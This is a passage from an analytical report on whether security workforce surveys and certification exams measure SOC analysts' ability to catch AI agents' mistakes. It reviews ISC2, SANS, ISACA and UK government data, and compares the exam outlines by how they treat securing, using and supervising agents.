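For years the best-known number in this debate was ISC2's estimate of the global "workforce gap". Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reported the last estimate, which was that 5.5 million people worked in security and another 4.8 million were needed.

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that the gap of 4.8 million was the difference between the number of professionals survey participants said their organisations required to be properly secure and the number already at work. It was not a count of vacancies, so a respondent who thought the team needed two more colleagues added to the gap even if the employer had no plan or money to hire them. The estimate could also grow while the workforce stayed the same size. ISC2 had put the number of workers needed in 2023 at 9.5 million, and its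 later figures for the gap and the workforce add up to 10.3 million, although the number at work had stalled.

ISC2 dropped the estimate from its 2025 study because, it said, respondents in 2024 and 2025 had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. It did not call the old method faulty, and it acknowledged that teams still report being short of staff. The explanation is a little odd, since the second most pressing problem can still be worth measuring. But the loss matters little for oversight, because a global total could not show whether a particular team has enough people on the night shift to read what its agent sends them. ISC2 released the 2025 study on 4 December 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so these remain its latest figures on staffing.

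Job advertisements, by contrast, suggest that demand is weak. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reported data from the recruitment firm CyberSN showing that security job postings had fallen to a four-year low. That is hard to reconcile with employers competing for scarce workers, but it is consistent with a shortage in ISC2's sense, where teams need people whom their employers will not pay for. In ISC2's 2025 study, 39% of respondents reported a hiring freeze in security over the previous year, and 33% said their organisation lacked the budget to staff its team adequately.

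### Skills ahead of headcount

ISC2's 2025 study drew on an online survey of 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces. Of these, 59% said their team had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. AI was the skill they most often named, at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%. On numbers of staff, 34% said their team was the right size and 4% said it had people to spare. That leaves 62% or 63%, depending on rounding, with too few people, about five points lower than in 2024. (For 2024, ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024) gave a figure of 67%.)

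Debra Taylor, then ISC2's acting chief executive, concluded in a statement from ISC2 (2025) that the most pressing concern "isn't headcount but skills". The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because most respondents still say their teams have too few people, and many must have both problems. The two percentages also use different cut-offs: the 59% for skills needs excludes milder ones, while the 62% for staff shortages includes slight ones. Counting milder needs, 95% of respondents reported at least one, but few professionals could look down a long list of specialisms and say that their team lacked nothing.

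The SANS Institute and GIAC, its certification arm, surveyed 947 people for SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). Of these, 72% were security leaders, 16% worked in human resources or recruitment, and 12% did both. Asked which was the greater problem, 60% chose "not having the right staff" and 40% chose "not enough staff". A year earlier, the two answers were four points apart. The percentages exclude people who were unsure, according to the full report, SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026).

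A forced choice shows which problem respondents consider worse, but a manager with severe problems of both kinds can report only one. The answer "not having the right staff" is also ambiguous. SANS treats it as a skills gap that training can close, but a manager whose team has nobody who can analyse malware might choose it to mean that the company should hire someone who can.

There is also some reason to doubt the jump from four points to twenty. In the same survey, the share of organisations saying that regulation affected their hiring rose from 40% to 95% in one year. New rules had come into force, but employers seldom change that fast, and a different mix of respondents or a reworded question could produce a jump of that size. Either could also have widened the reported gap between skills and staffing. ISC2's rise of 15 points in a year is smaller but raises a similar doubt, because workers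 did not lose their skills between 2024 and 2025, though new tools may well have made their jobs harder.

The commercial interest of ISC2 and SANS is another reason for caution, and ISACA has a similar interest. *What's the state of cybersecurity in the coming year?* (2026) promotes ISACA's survey on the same page as its credentials and team training. This does not show that the finding is false. The estimated gap of 4.8 million workers also suited ISC2, which certifies newcomers, yet ISC2 dropped that figure.

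Some of the findings suggest that courses alone may not fix the skills shortage, because staff lack the time to take them. When SANS asked about barriers to training, 60% named lack of time due to workload as the greatest. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said their teams had no time or resources to train people, and another quarter said their organisations had filled roles with underqualified or inexperienced people. Among the causes of skills needs, "not having the budget to hire enough people" came within one point of being unable to find people with the right skills. Rob T. Lee of SANS said the problem was more about skills than headcount, but his explanation, that staff are too busy running today's operations to learn anything new, sounds a lot like a staff shortage.

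So each shortage makes the other worse. A SOC with four analysts on a rota for six cannot easily send one away for a week to practise on faulty agents, and the analysts who stay have even less time to learn from the verdicts they review. The case for training depends on someone covering those shifts, and employers do not seem eager to arrange that. In ISC2's 2025 study, 28% of respondents said their organisations let staff develop professionally during working hours. In the SANS survey, 54% of organisations had written policies on AI but only 38% gave staff comprehensive training in AI security. ISACA (2025) found that the share of enterprises training non-security staff to move into security had fallen from 41% to 29% in a year.

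ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, also got a different ranking of the problems when it asked what makes the job stressful. Its 2026 survey had about 1,800 respondents worldwide, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026). *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 57% of the European respondents blamed unrealistic expectations and too much work, while 35% blamed insufficiently trained or skilled colleagues. In the same group, 56% said their teams were understaffed, barely changed from the 58% in ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025). People may name AI or cloud expertise when asked what their team lacks, but workload when asked what makes the job stressful.

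The UK government's surveys are better evidence than the industry surveys that the skills gap is real. The government doesn't sell certification exams, and it surveys representative samples of businesses, charities and public bodies rather than whoever chooses to respond. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024) found that 44% of businesses had skills gaps in basic technical areas. Gaps in incident management, the handling of an attack after it is detected, rose from 27% in 2020 to 48% in 2024. Incident management is close to what a SOC does, but many ordinary businesses have no SOC, and even the 2025 edition covers only the calendar year 2024, before most analysts had an agent to supervise. The figures therefore show that many organisations were already weak in a skill that overseers need, but not whether agents have made matters better or worse.

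### What happens inside the SOC

Most of these respondents do not work in a SOC. Security analysts made up 5% of ISC2's 2025 sample, and people who mainly secure other companies' networks, including from external SOCs, made up 12%. With 16,029 responses, chance alone would shift ISC2's overall percentages by less than one point, but a sample of mostly managers, engineers and consultants does not represent SOC analysts.

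*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) comes closer, with responses from 444 people working in monitoring or security operations and 69 senior executives, who answered a separate questionnaire. But only 160 of the 444 were SOC analysts, security analysts or security administrators, and at least 110 were managers or directors. The security company Horizon3.ai sponsored the survey, and the report advertises SANS courses.

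Of the 444, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% worked in a SOC that had made these tools a defined part of its operations. The other 43% used them without such an arrangement. An analyst might, for example, paste a suspicious email into a chatbot and decide alone how much to believe the answer, while a colleague does something else. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

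The warning is reasonable, but the 43% figure does not measure the risk. The question was whether AI was part of the SOC's defined operations, and someone using a tool informally may still check its output carefully. "AI or machine-learning tools" also covers much more than agents, including older software that scores how unusual a login is. The figure is more relevant to the redesign view. Where nobody has agreed how the SOC uses AI, there are probably no rules for which cases go to a person, and training the analysts would not create them.

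Leaders and staff gave very different accounts of hiring. Among the executives, 59% said management paid close attention to the SOC's needs in hiring and keeping people, compared with 32% of the 444 staff. The executives' share is about 41 people, so the exact figure is imprecise, but a 27-point gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. Crowley presents the two groups as describing the same organisations. However, they answered separately and the report does not match them by employer, so some of the difference may come from executives at better-run companies being more willing to take part. He also writes that the gap has persisted in every year the question was asked, which is puzzling because 2026 was the first year with a dedicated questionnaire for leaders.

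The disagreement matters for oversight because executives decide how many people review an agent's work. An executive who believes staffing is under control may see no reason to shorten a reviewer's queue. But another 22% of executives said that management listened to requests about keeping staff without grasping the urgency, and 14% said that it did not engage at all. Executives also said that staffing most limited their ability to fund security priorities, meaning headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff.

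The SOC survey doesn't show whether security teams lack people or skills. Respondents most often named "lack of skilled staff" as their main challenge, but that phrase could mean either, and it made up only 14% of answers.

### What counts as an AI skill

When 41% of ISC2's respondents named AI as a skills need, many readers will have pictured analysts who cannot supervise an agent. The respondents may have meant something else. ISC2 also asked which AI abilities security professionals need to develop, and the answers fall into groups that call for quite different people. Applied to the Manchester case, they look like this:

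| Kind of AI skill | What it would mean in the Manchester case | Matching answers in ISC2's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Getting an agent to search the clerk's logins and mailbox | Threat detection and response, 42%; threat modelling and risk assessment, 39% |
| Securing AI | Stopping an attacker's email from giving the agent instructions | Defending AI models, 35%; securing AI in cloud and similar systems, 31% |
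| Governing AI | Deciding whether the agent may disable accounts without approval | Governance and policy, 30%; data integrity and privacy, 30%; regulatory compliance, 29% |
| Supervising AI | Noticing that the agent relied on an old note about a Warsaw server | None |

The groups overlap somewhat. A person who uses an agent to investigate a login often checks its answer, and writing a good policy requires some idea of how agents fail. Still, someone could be excellent at defending a language model from attack and be unable to tell whether a payroll clerk's login looks normal. An employer could fill all the posts behind the 41% and still have nobody who can tell when an agent's verdict is wrong.

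If checking a verdict takes mostly the same knowledge as investigating an alert, as the training view holds, then the ISC2 study's figure for digital forensics and incident response matters more than its figure for AI. Only 22% of respondents named digital forensics and incident response as a skills need, down three points from 2024. This is mildly good news for oversight, since it suggests that more teams feel confident about investigating than about AI. It is hard to reconcile with the British figures on incident management, but much of the difference is probably explained by who was surveyed. The British researchers surveyed organisations of every kind, while ISC2 surveyed people who already work in security.

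Hiring managers and other professionals disagree on how urgent AI skills are. In the ISC2 study, 44% of professionals considered AI a technical skill in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers prioritized it when recruiting. From a single list of technical and other skills, the managers most often chose problem solving (29%). They may be right, because an analyst needs general reasoning to ask why an agent stopped searching after two queries.

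SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that the AI Workforce Consortium found AI skills in 28.5% of security job postings in the G7 economies, up from 14.2% a year earlier. In a related Cisco survey, 49% of employers said hands-on experience with AI agents was hard to find in junior candidates, and 48% said the same of technical depth in security. The 49% is the closest published measure of a shortage of supervisors, but "hands-on experience" could mean building an agent, giving one tasks or catching its mistakes, and only the last is direct practice at oversight. The 48% matters nearly as much, because junior analysts without technical depth will struggle to check an agent however often they have used one.

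The profession has not yet agreed on what these jobs involve. In October 2026, ISC2 started a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to map the future of careers in AI security (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). Until employers agree on job descriptions, survey respondents who tick "AI" have to guess what the word covers.

### More time spent checking

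One survey did cover reviewing AI output. In May 2026, ISC2 questioned 856 security professionals who use AI in their work. Over the previous year, 65% had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output, and 48% had spent less time on work that involved no AI.

Supporters of the training view can fairly read this as a sign that the job is turning into supervision, while supporters of the limits view can reply that checking uses up time the tools were meant to save. The figures don't show which reading is right, because they record only the direction of change. An analyst whose checking rose from five minutes a day to ten counts the same as one who now spends the whole afternoon on it. They also don't show how much output there was to check. If the agent's verdicts tripled while checking time doubled, each verdict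 got less attention on average than before.

AI had reduced work-related stress for 48% of the respondents and increased it for 32%. Those whose stress rose were more likely than those whose stress fell to be spending extra time deciding what to trust (76% against 57%) and reviewing output (74% against 57%). Supervising AI may wear people out, but anxious people may also check more, and a badly run team may produce both the stress and the checking. Extra checking evidently doesn't have to make the job worse, since more than half of the people whose stress fell were also spending more time on review.

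Employers expected 24% of respondents to act often or very often on output they did not fully understand. Another 40% faced this expectation sometimes, and 36% rarely or never did. Among people whose stress had increased, 34% faced it often, compared with 23% of those whose stress had decreased.

The question was about understanding how the AI had produced its output, and an overseer can do without some of that understanding. The analyst in the Manchester SOC does not need to know what happened inside the language model if they can open the login records and see the four refusals on the clerk's phone. ISC2's question does not distinguish analysts who can open the evidence from those who see only a summary, so the 24% probably includes some people who could check the evidence.

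When ISC2 asked who is accountable for a wrong outcome, half of respondents named human decision-makers, 21% said it depended on how serious the problem was, 10% said accountability was ambiguous, and 8% said nobody was clearly accountable. Unclear accountability can also weaken oversight, because reviewers who don't know whether a mistake is theirs to correct may leave it for somebody else.

ISC2 derived its most striking number from the same question, reporting that 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. It inferred this rather than asking directly. One possible answer was that the respondent had not yet encountered such an outcome, and ISC2 counted everyone who chose a different answer as having encountered one. Some of those people may have been describing their employer's policy. Even at face value, the 89% doesn't measure how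 often AI is wrong, since one bad recommendation in a year would be enough for a respondent to be counted. It also leaves out mistakes that no one noticed, which matter most for judging oversight.

Over-reliance on AI recommendations greatly concerned 62% of respondents, and undetected errors that spread quickly across systems greatly concerned 61%. About 80% thought it very important to know when to override or ignore a recommendation, but that does not mean they have this skill.

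ISC2 compared its results with a 2025 finding by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that 66% of employees in general had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Asking the 856 security professionals the same question would have tested their habits better than asking about time, though the results would still have depended on them admitting to a lapse that their profession warns others about.

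### The missing catch rate

None of these surveys reports how well people find an agent's errors. They record what respondents believe their teams lack, how their use of time has changed and what worries them. Respondents can be sincerely wrong about all of this, especially in oversight, because reviewers usually never hear about the mistakes they miss. An analyst who catches 20% of an agent's errors could sincerely report spending more time on validation, feeling less stressed and needing no further training.

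A questionnaire could get somewhat closer by giving each respondent ten finished investigations, telling them that some might contain errors, and counting both the errors they found and the correct verdicts they rejected. Comparing analysts who had taken a course with similar colleagues who had not would then provide some evidence about a skills gap in supervision itself. The results would still overstate how well analysts perform at work, as any classroom test does. To learn whether a staff shortage was to blame, researchers would also have to vary the number of cases and measure how far the same person's results fell as the number rose.

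Security teams rehearse for other emergencies, and exercises for AI-related incidents might provide such evidence, but most organisations have never run one. Mascellino reported that in ISACA's 2026 survey, 37% of organisations used AI to automate threat detection and response, up eight points in a year, yet 71% had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident and just 3% had mature, formal runbooks for one. The exercises ISACA had in mind cover leaks of sensitive data through AI systems, AI-assisted fraud and misuse by employees, so a team could complete all of them without having to spot a wrong verdict from its own agent.

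Everyday records are not much help either. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC measure for ten years, and 70% of respondents still use it. An intrusion that an agent wrongly dismisses is never recorded as an incident, so this measure does not reflect the mistake.

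## What certifications test about AI agents

An employer that cannot measure catch rates may look at certificates instead. Security professionals earn them by passing exams set by a membership body, a training company or a software vendor. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that employers often use the best-known ones as a proxy for knowledge and experience. A certificate is also the obvious evidence to show an auditor who asks whether the people overseeing an agent are competent. The main certifiers have recently added AI to their existing exams or launched new ones.

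Certifiers keep their exam questions secret but publish outlines of what candidates should know or be able to do. The parts about agents cover three abilities, each of which would lead to a different question about the Manchester case.

The first ability is securing agents against attack. An examiner might describe an email in the clerk's inbox that falsely calls the Warsaw login a planned test, and ask which control would have stopped the agent from being misled. The second is using agents for security work. A question might ask how to connect an agent to the mailbox records so that it can search for forwarding rules. The third is supervising an agent's decisions. The examiner might present a finished investigation in which the agent closed the alert because of an old note about a Warsaw server, and ask whether to accept the verdict.

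Some topics fit more than one ability. For example, limiting what an agent can access reduces the harm if it is hijacked or makes a mistake. A fair rule is to count a topic as supervision only if the candidate has to judge an agent's output or decide when a person must judge it. General knowledge of AI law and company policy then falls outside all three abilities.

### Securing agents

Security exams have always been mostly about protecting systems, and certifiers have largely treated AI as one more system to protect. CompTIA, which certifies IT staff, launched an exam called SecAI+ (code CY0-001) on 17 February 2026. It is meant for people with three or four years in IT and about two in security. In its outline, CompTIA (2025) divides the exam like this:

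| Part of SecAI+ | Share of the exam |
|---|---|
| Basic AI concepts related to cybersecurity | 17% |
| Securing AI systems | 40% |
| AI-assisted security | 24% |
| AI governance, risk and compliance | 19% |

The largest part of CompTIA's exam covers prompt injection, poisoned training data, stolen models and the controls against them. Most of this concerns AI systems in general. Agents appear by name once, as "agent access" in a list of four kinds of access that candidates must know how to control. CompTIA does not explain whether this means what an agent may access or who may access the agent.

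In April 2026, ISC2 (2026) published guidance on where AI belongs in each of its nine exams. According to the guidance, candidates for the SSCP, an exam for hands-on administrators, learn to manage the identities of AI agents from creation to removal. The section on the CISSP, ISC2's best-known exam for experienced professionals, also covers agents' identities, along with the risk that an agent could gain access to sensitive data it should not reach. Even candidates for the entry-level exam, Certified in Cybersecurity (CC), are expected to check that "bots" have only the permissions their tasks require.

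Managing an agent's access means giving it its own account, limiting what the account can do and closing the account when the agent is no longer in use. This skill is useful for oversight because an agent without permission to wipe laptops cannot wipe one by mistake. Supporters of the redesign view would count it among the more valuable skills tested on any of these exams.

Other exams go deeper into the engineering. GIAC's AI Platform Security exam (GAIPS), which GIAC planned to put on general sale on 28 July 2026, covers how to design and protect agentic systems. It is mainly for developers, engineers and auditors. One of its objectives is "Agentic Systems and AI Integrations", and the related SANS Institute course follows the exam's objectives. GIAC expects candidates for another of its exams to know how to exploit agents and the trust between connected systems.

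Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam SC-500* is for security engineers who work with its cloud products. They must control access for agents' identities, configure guardrails and work out the "blast radius" of a risky agent identity, meaning how far the damage could spread.

All this protects a company from agents that somebody has attacked. It helps much less with the old note about the Warsaw server, because no attacker wrote it. The agent had the right permissions and received no malicious instruction, but it was wrong.

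### Using agents

The 24% of SecAI+ on AI-assisted security seems closer to the work of a SOC, although part of it covers how attackers use AI. Candidates should be able to use AI to automate security tasks, and CompTIA lists "AI agents" under this objective with no sub-items. The next item, on automated software testing and release, has six. CompTIA says its lists are not exhaustive, so the exam may cover agents in more depth than the outline suggests, but a candidate who studied only the listed topics would learn very little about them.

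GIAC's AI Security Automation Engineer exam (GASAE) is much fuller, and GIAC lists SOC analysts first among its intended candidates. Its ten objectives include automating incident response, building AI-assisted workflows in the cloud and using agentic AI to improve a SOC. Candidates do practical tasks on virtual machines with real security tools. None of the objectives mentions checking whether an agent reached the right conclusion. Two SANS instructors, Jeroen Vandeleur and Jason Ostrom, explain the exam's purpose on the exam's page by saying that the market is looking for "builders" rather than "observers".

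That may well be true of the job market, but a SOC that lets agents close alerts needs both, and the person who builds a workflow is not always the best judge of its results. Builders do know which records their agent searches and which it ignores, though. A builder reviewing the closed Warsaw alert might immediately ask why the agent never opened the mailbox.

ISC2's guidance treats AI mainly as a remedy for alert fatigue, which occurs when analysts see so many alerts that they stop paying close attention to them. In the CISSP section, ISC2 describes AI that connects related events and gives analysts better context, so that they can respond faster. The section on the entry-level exam makes a similar point about SIEMs. Neither section mentions that the AI's own output can add to the backlog analysts have to review.

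The section on the ISSMP, ISC2's exam for security managers, goes further and describes AI that detects and repairs problems autonomously. ISC2 suggests adding "AI Security Analysts" to the team to work out how attackers evade algorithms, but it assigns nobody to review the decisions of the SOC's own AI.

Microsoft's exam for security operations analysts, SC-200, matches the daily work of a SOC most closely. Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam SC-200* listed seven tasks on Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security teams, for the version of the exam that took effect on 22 January 2026. Candidates had to connect Security Copilot to data sources, manage its permissions and investigate incidents with it. They also had to monitor its capacity and cost, but none of the tasks covered monitoring whether its answers were right.

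Microsoft removed that group of tasks in April 2026. The outline in force since 28 July instead includes investigating incidents "by using agentic AI", with Security Copilot as one example. This better describes what analysts now do, but the task is still to use the agent.

### Supervising agents

CompTIA's SecAI+ lists "human-in-the-loop", "human oversight" and "human validation" as design principles, under an objective that requires candidates to explain why security matters throughout an AI system's life. Many of the exam's other objectives begin "Given a scenario" and require candidates to implement, use or analyse something. Candidates therefore have to explain oversight but not carry it out. Most people, including analysts who approve requests without reading them, could read a page about checking an agent's work and then explain why it is important.

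CompTIA puts "overreliance" at the end of a list of attacks, although a reviewer can trust an agent too much without an attacker being involved. It offers eight compensating controls for the whole list, including encryption, access controls and prompt firewalls. None of them gives a reviewer better evidence or a reason to doubt a fluent answer, though limiting the rate of requests might incidentally shorten the review queue.

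Another SecAI+ objective comes closer. Candidates must be able to set up monitoring and auditing of AI systems, including audits for hallucinations and accuracy, which is a form of later review. The objective begins "Given a scenario", so an exam question could ask how a SOC should sample and reinvestigate closed alerts. But the objective only lists topics, and that isn't enough to tell whether any question does ask this.

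ISC2's guidance describes supervision most plainly for its most junior exam, the CC. ISC2 expects candidates to tell a routine automated block from "a high-priority event that requires human intervention". A newcomer in a SOC will need this supervisory skill every day. But it concerns which outputs deserve a person's attention, and an output that looks routine can still be wrong.

The sections on senior exams treat oversight mostly as something to design. Architects should provide logs that let human overseers verify automated decisions, and engineers should ensure that the "human-in-the-loop" can control autonomous functions. Managers should agree on acceptable error thresholds with colleagues and stop the release of a model that exceeds them. All of this is compatible with the redesign view. ISC2 does not explain the hard part, how a manager would find out the error rate of an agent already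 in use.

ISC2's guidance is limited evidence of what the exams test. It reads more like an explanation of how AI could fit each exam than a list of what the questions cover, and ISC2 tells candidates that it does not replace the exam outlines. Parts of the April version also seem to be in the wrong place. Under the architecture exam, the passage on governance is about identities, and vice versa.

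Another problem is that the guidance draws on a CISSP outline that took effect on 15 April 2024, before most SOCs had an agent to supervise. ISC2 refreshes its exams every three years, so the next CISSP outline would arrive around April 2027. ISC2 can change questions without changing an outline, and according to Axios it added AI-related questions to all nine exams in 2025. The entry-level exam is more current, with a new outline from 1 September 2026. ISC2 expanded the guidance on that exam in September, and describes its AI content as covering the protection of AI systems, AI-related risks, AI-assisted attacks and the use of AI in defence.

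Only one certifier explicitly lists oversight as a task. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* describes a 90-question exam for people who manage AI security. Governance and risk management each make up 31% of the exam, and technologies and controls make up 38%. Number 20 of its 22 supporting tasks is to "conduct risk-based human oversight of AI inputs/outputs", including their quality, explainability and robustness. "Conduct" is the right verb, and "risk-based" suggests that candidates should scrutinize disabling a payroll account more closely than looking up an address.

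Still, oversight is one task in 22. If ISACA spread its questions evenly over the tasks, which it does not claim to do, about four of the 90 would concern oversight. The exam is also for managers, while analysts usually read the verdicts overnight. ISACA's newer exam on AI risk is further from analysts' work. It covers the governance and management of AI risk, and ISACA designed it for people who already hold certain qualifications, mostly in risk, audit or security.

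The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers the *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* with Northeastern University for people who lead AI adoption. Its ten listed modules range from introductory AI to data privacy. No module title mentions agents or human oversight, although the modules on ethics and governance may well touch on both.

SC-200 tests one part of supervision, although Microsoft does not call it that. Both the January outline and the current one include setting "automation levels" for groups of computers. These levels determine whether Microsoft's software fixes a problem on a laptop by itself or waits for somebody to approve the fix. An analyst who sets them is choosing between prior approval and later review, perhaps for thousands of machines at once. The January outline also included investigating email fraud and ransomware that the software had already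 identified and begun to disrupt. Doing that well includes asking whether the software was right, but the outline does not mention this.

Sorted by ability, the exams look like this:

| Exam | Mainly for | Securing agents | Using agents | Supervising agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ | Security staff with some experience | Agent access; prompt injection | "AI agents", without detail | Explaining human oversight; auditing output for accuracy |
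| CC | Newcomers | Permissions of bots | AI-assisted detection | Telling routine blocks from events that need a person |
| SSCP | Administrators | Agents' identities | AI-assisted triage | None stated |
| CISSP | Experienced professionals | Agents' identities; prompt injection | Reducing alert fatigue | Watching for declining performance |
| ISSMP | Senior managers | Response to attacks on AI | Automated detection and repair | Agreeing on acceptable error thresholds |
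| AAISM | Managers of AI security | AI architecture and controls | AI security tools | Risk-based oversight of inputs and outputs |
| GASAE | SOC analysts and automation engineers | None stated | Building automated and agentic workflows | None stated |
| GAIPS | Developers, engineers and auditors | Designing and securing agentic systems | None stated | None stated |
| TAISE | Leaders of AI adoption | AI threats and cloud security | Uses of generative AI | None stated |
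| SC-200 | SOC analysts | None stated | Investigating with agentic AI | Setting automation levels |
| SC-500 | Security engineers | Agents' identities, access and guardrails | Enabling Security Copilot agents | None stated |

The last column has the most empty cells. Its entries include explaining oversight, which is knowledge, and setting automation levels, which is design. Only the CC and AAISM entries describe a person dealing with an AI system's output as it arrives. Certifiers write outlines in broad terms, so an exam with an empty cell may still have a question on the subject, but an employer has no grounds for assuming that it does.

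ISC2 may eventually fill some of the gap. On 15 July 2026, ISC2 (2026) announced a certification in AI security, and said it expected a pilot exam by the end of the year. It listed validating AI outputs and overseeing automated systems as examples of how the work is changing. A week later, its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Axios that he hoped for beta testing in early 2027 and that ISC2 would spend the next five months settling the scope and audience. But two of the staff in charge said on ISC2's website that they were still exploring whether a specialised exam was needed, and spoke of the certification "if it moves forward". As of early December 2026, ISC2 does not seem to have published an outline.

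The announcement invites volunteers to define the skills needed "to secure AI systems, manage AI threats and mitigate AI risk", which mostly fall under the first ability. It doesn't emphasize supervision, but the exam could still cover it, depending on what the volunteers say about their jobs.

### Could a candidate pass without catching a mistake?

None of these outlines requires candidates to find planted errors in an agent's investigation under time pressure. The SANS workshop in Melbourne, where participants approve or reject an agent's findings, comes closer than any of the exams, but it has no pass or fail result.

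The exams put candidates under time pressure, but examiners write the questions to fit the time. According to CompTIA's *SecAI+* page, candidates get up to 60 questions in 60 minutes. At the maximum, that is one minute per question, slightly less than the 72 seconds available to the analyst with 400 requests. GASAE allows about two minutes and twelve seconds per question. An exam question supplies the evidence, leaves out most of what doesn't matter, and has an answer. But an agent's case file can include dozens of searches, and the decisive fact may be that the agent never ran a particular search.

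Multiple-choice questions have a more basic weakness as evidence of oversight, since their wording can give away the problem an analyst would have to notice at work. Suppose an examiner used the Warsaw case to ask what an analyst should do when an agent closes a suspicious login as harmless because its memory contains an outdated note. Candidates learn from the question that the note is outdated, so they only have to choose a sensible response. At work, the analyst sees "login via company server in Warsaw, harmless" and has to think of asking whether the server still exists.

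Exam candidates, like students on a course, know to look for mistakes. Failing is informative, because someone who cannot recognise a problem in an exam is unlikely to recognise one at the end of a night shift. A pass is much weaker evidence that a candidate would notice problems at work.

Even if an exam included a few excellent questions on supervision, an employer could not tell from the certificate whether the holder had answered any of them correctly, because the pass marks allow many wrong answers. TAISE has six questions on each of its ten modules and a pass mark of 80%, so a candidate can get 12 wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't mention a minimum score for each module, and unless there is one, someone could get every question on two modules wrong and still pass. GASAE's pass mark of 70% allows 24 wrong answers out of 82.

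Hands-on exams avoid some of these problems. GIAC's practical format puts candidates on working machines, where they have to find answers rather than just recognise them. GIAC says its machine-learning exam uses this format, and so does its exam on offensive AI, which covers using AI for phishing, deepfakes and malware. The trial version of GAIPS was a two-hour exam with both practical and multiple-choice questions, according to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*. GIAC could presumably load an agent's finished investigation, with its logs, onto one of these machines and ask candidates whether the agent's verdict is correct. This would be a much better test of overseeing agents than anything in the current outlines.

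Such an exam would still not reproduce the job, because agents' mistakes can be too rare to test in a few hours. Suppose an agent is wrong in 2% of its verdicts, as in the earlier example of 20 mistakes in 1,000. To see how a candidate handles ten mistakes, the examiner would need about 500 cases, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each. A two-hour exam would fit only 40 cases and contain fewer than one mistake on average, so the result would depend almost entirely on luck. An examiner can get a reliable score by making errors common, say ten in 40, but candidates will then soon learn to expect them.

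### The case for the certifiers

Certification exams aim to establish that a person knows what the job requires, and certifiers could reasonably say they never promised a catch rate. ISC2, for example, begins with a job task analysis, in which practitioners describe the work and what it takes to do it. Experts then plan the exam, write questions, review one another's and set the pass mark. In a statement from ISC2 (2026), its chief operating officer, Casey Marks, said this process keeps the exams current with changing roles and the skills people need to secure their organisations.

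A job analysis has a clear advantage over asking a few experts what they find interesting about AI, but it can miss the skills needed to supervise agents. It records work as people do it now, and supervising agents is new, poorly defined and often informal. The many SOC staff who use AI without any agreed arrangement may not list "checking the agent's verdicts" as a task, because nobody has assigned it to them. If most of them approve requests without reading them, a survey of what they do is unlikely to reveal the skill they aren't using. The roughly 5,000 volunteers ISC2 mentions can help only if some of them have supervised agents properly.

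Certifiers are more convincing when they argue for lasting foundations. ISC2 (2026) wants its new certification to rest on a "durable foundation", and values experienced CISSP holders because they know how to apply old principles to new technology. Recent changes to the SC-200 exam support this view. An analyst who learned last winter to create promptbooks, Security Copilot's saved sequences of instructions, saw the topic removed from the exam within months. Knowing what a malicious forwarding rule looks like has remained useful through several generations of security tools, and is still as useful now that teams work with AI agents.

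If that is right, the parts of these exams unrelated to AI may test oversight skills better than the parts about AI. SC-200 candidates learn to investigate compromised accounts, search audit logs and trace what happened on a device. Those are nearly all the skills an analyst needs to redo the agent's work in the Manchester case. SecAI+ candidates learn how an attacker might poison a model, which would not help much with that work. A manager choosing between two otherwise similar people to review login verdicts could sensibly prefer the one with SC-200. For deciding how to protect the agent from malicious emails, the manager would probably prefer the one with SecAI+.

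The argument for foundations has limits, because analysts also need to know how agents fail, and ISC2's three-year cycle is slow for adding that knowledge. Microsoft revised SC-200 three times between January and July 2026, and holders must renew the certification every year through a free online assessment. That keeps the exam close to the product, but some of what it tests soon goes out of date. ISC2 also argues, reasonably, that without common standards every employer will define AI skills differently.

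### No link to performance yet

A careful job analysis can show that an exam covers the right subjects, but neither it nor the process of setting a pass mark shows whether people who pass do the work better than people who fail. GIAC, for example, sets the pass mark for GASAE with what it calls a "psychometric standard-setting study." Such studies usually rely on experts to judge how many questions a barely competent candidate should get right, and they do not track how candidates later perform in their SOCs.

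No published study seems to have linked any of these credentials to how well people catch an agent's mistakes. This is not surprising for the AI exams, most of which are less than a year old, but there is also no such study for the CISSP, which is far older. ISC2 nonetheless said in announcing its new exam that it would give organisations "greater confidence in their teams' abilities to protect their operations". It may do so, but that confidence would be misplaced if reviewers miss most of the errors.

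To test whether a certification exam measures the ability to catch an AI agent's mistakes, a study could compare analysts with similar experience and check whether those with higher exam scores catch more mistakes without rejecting more correct verdicts. Comparing certified analysts with uncertified ones would not settle this. CISSP holders tend to have years of experience, which ISC2 requires for full certification, so they might catch more mistakes even if the exam had taught them nothing. Certifiers are well placed to run the study because they hold everyone's scores, including those of people who failed.

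Such a study could also use a realistic error rate, which an exam can't do because each candidate would see too few errors to be judged on. If 500 volunteers each reviewed 50 investigations containing a single error, the group would have 500 chances to catch a mistake. ISC2 is about to recruit volunteers for a pilot exam and could ask them to stay another two and a half hours for the study.

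## What workforce frameworks and degree programmes teach

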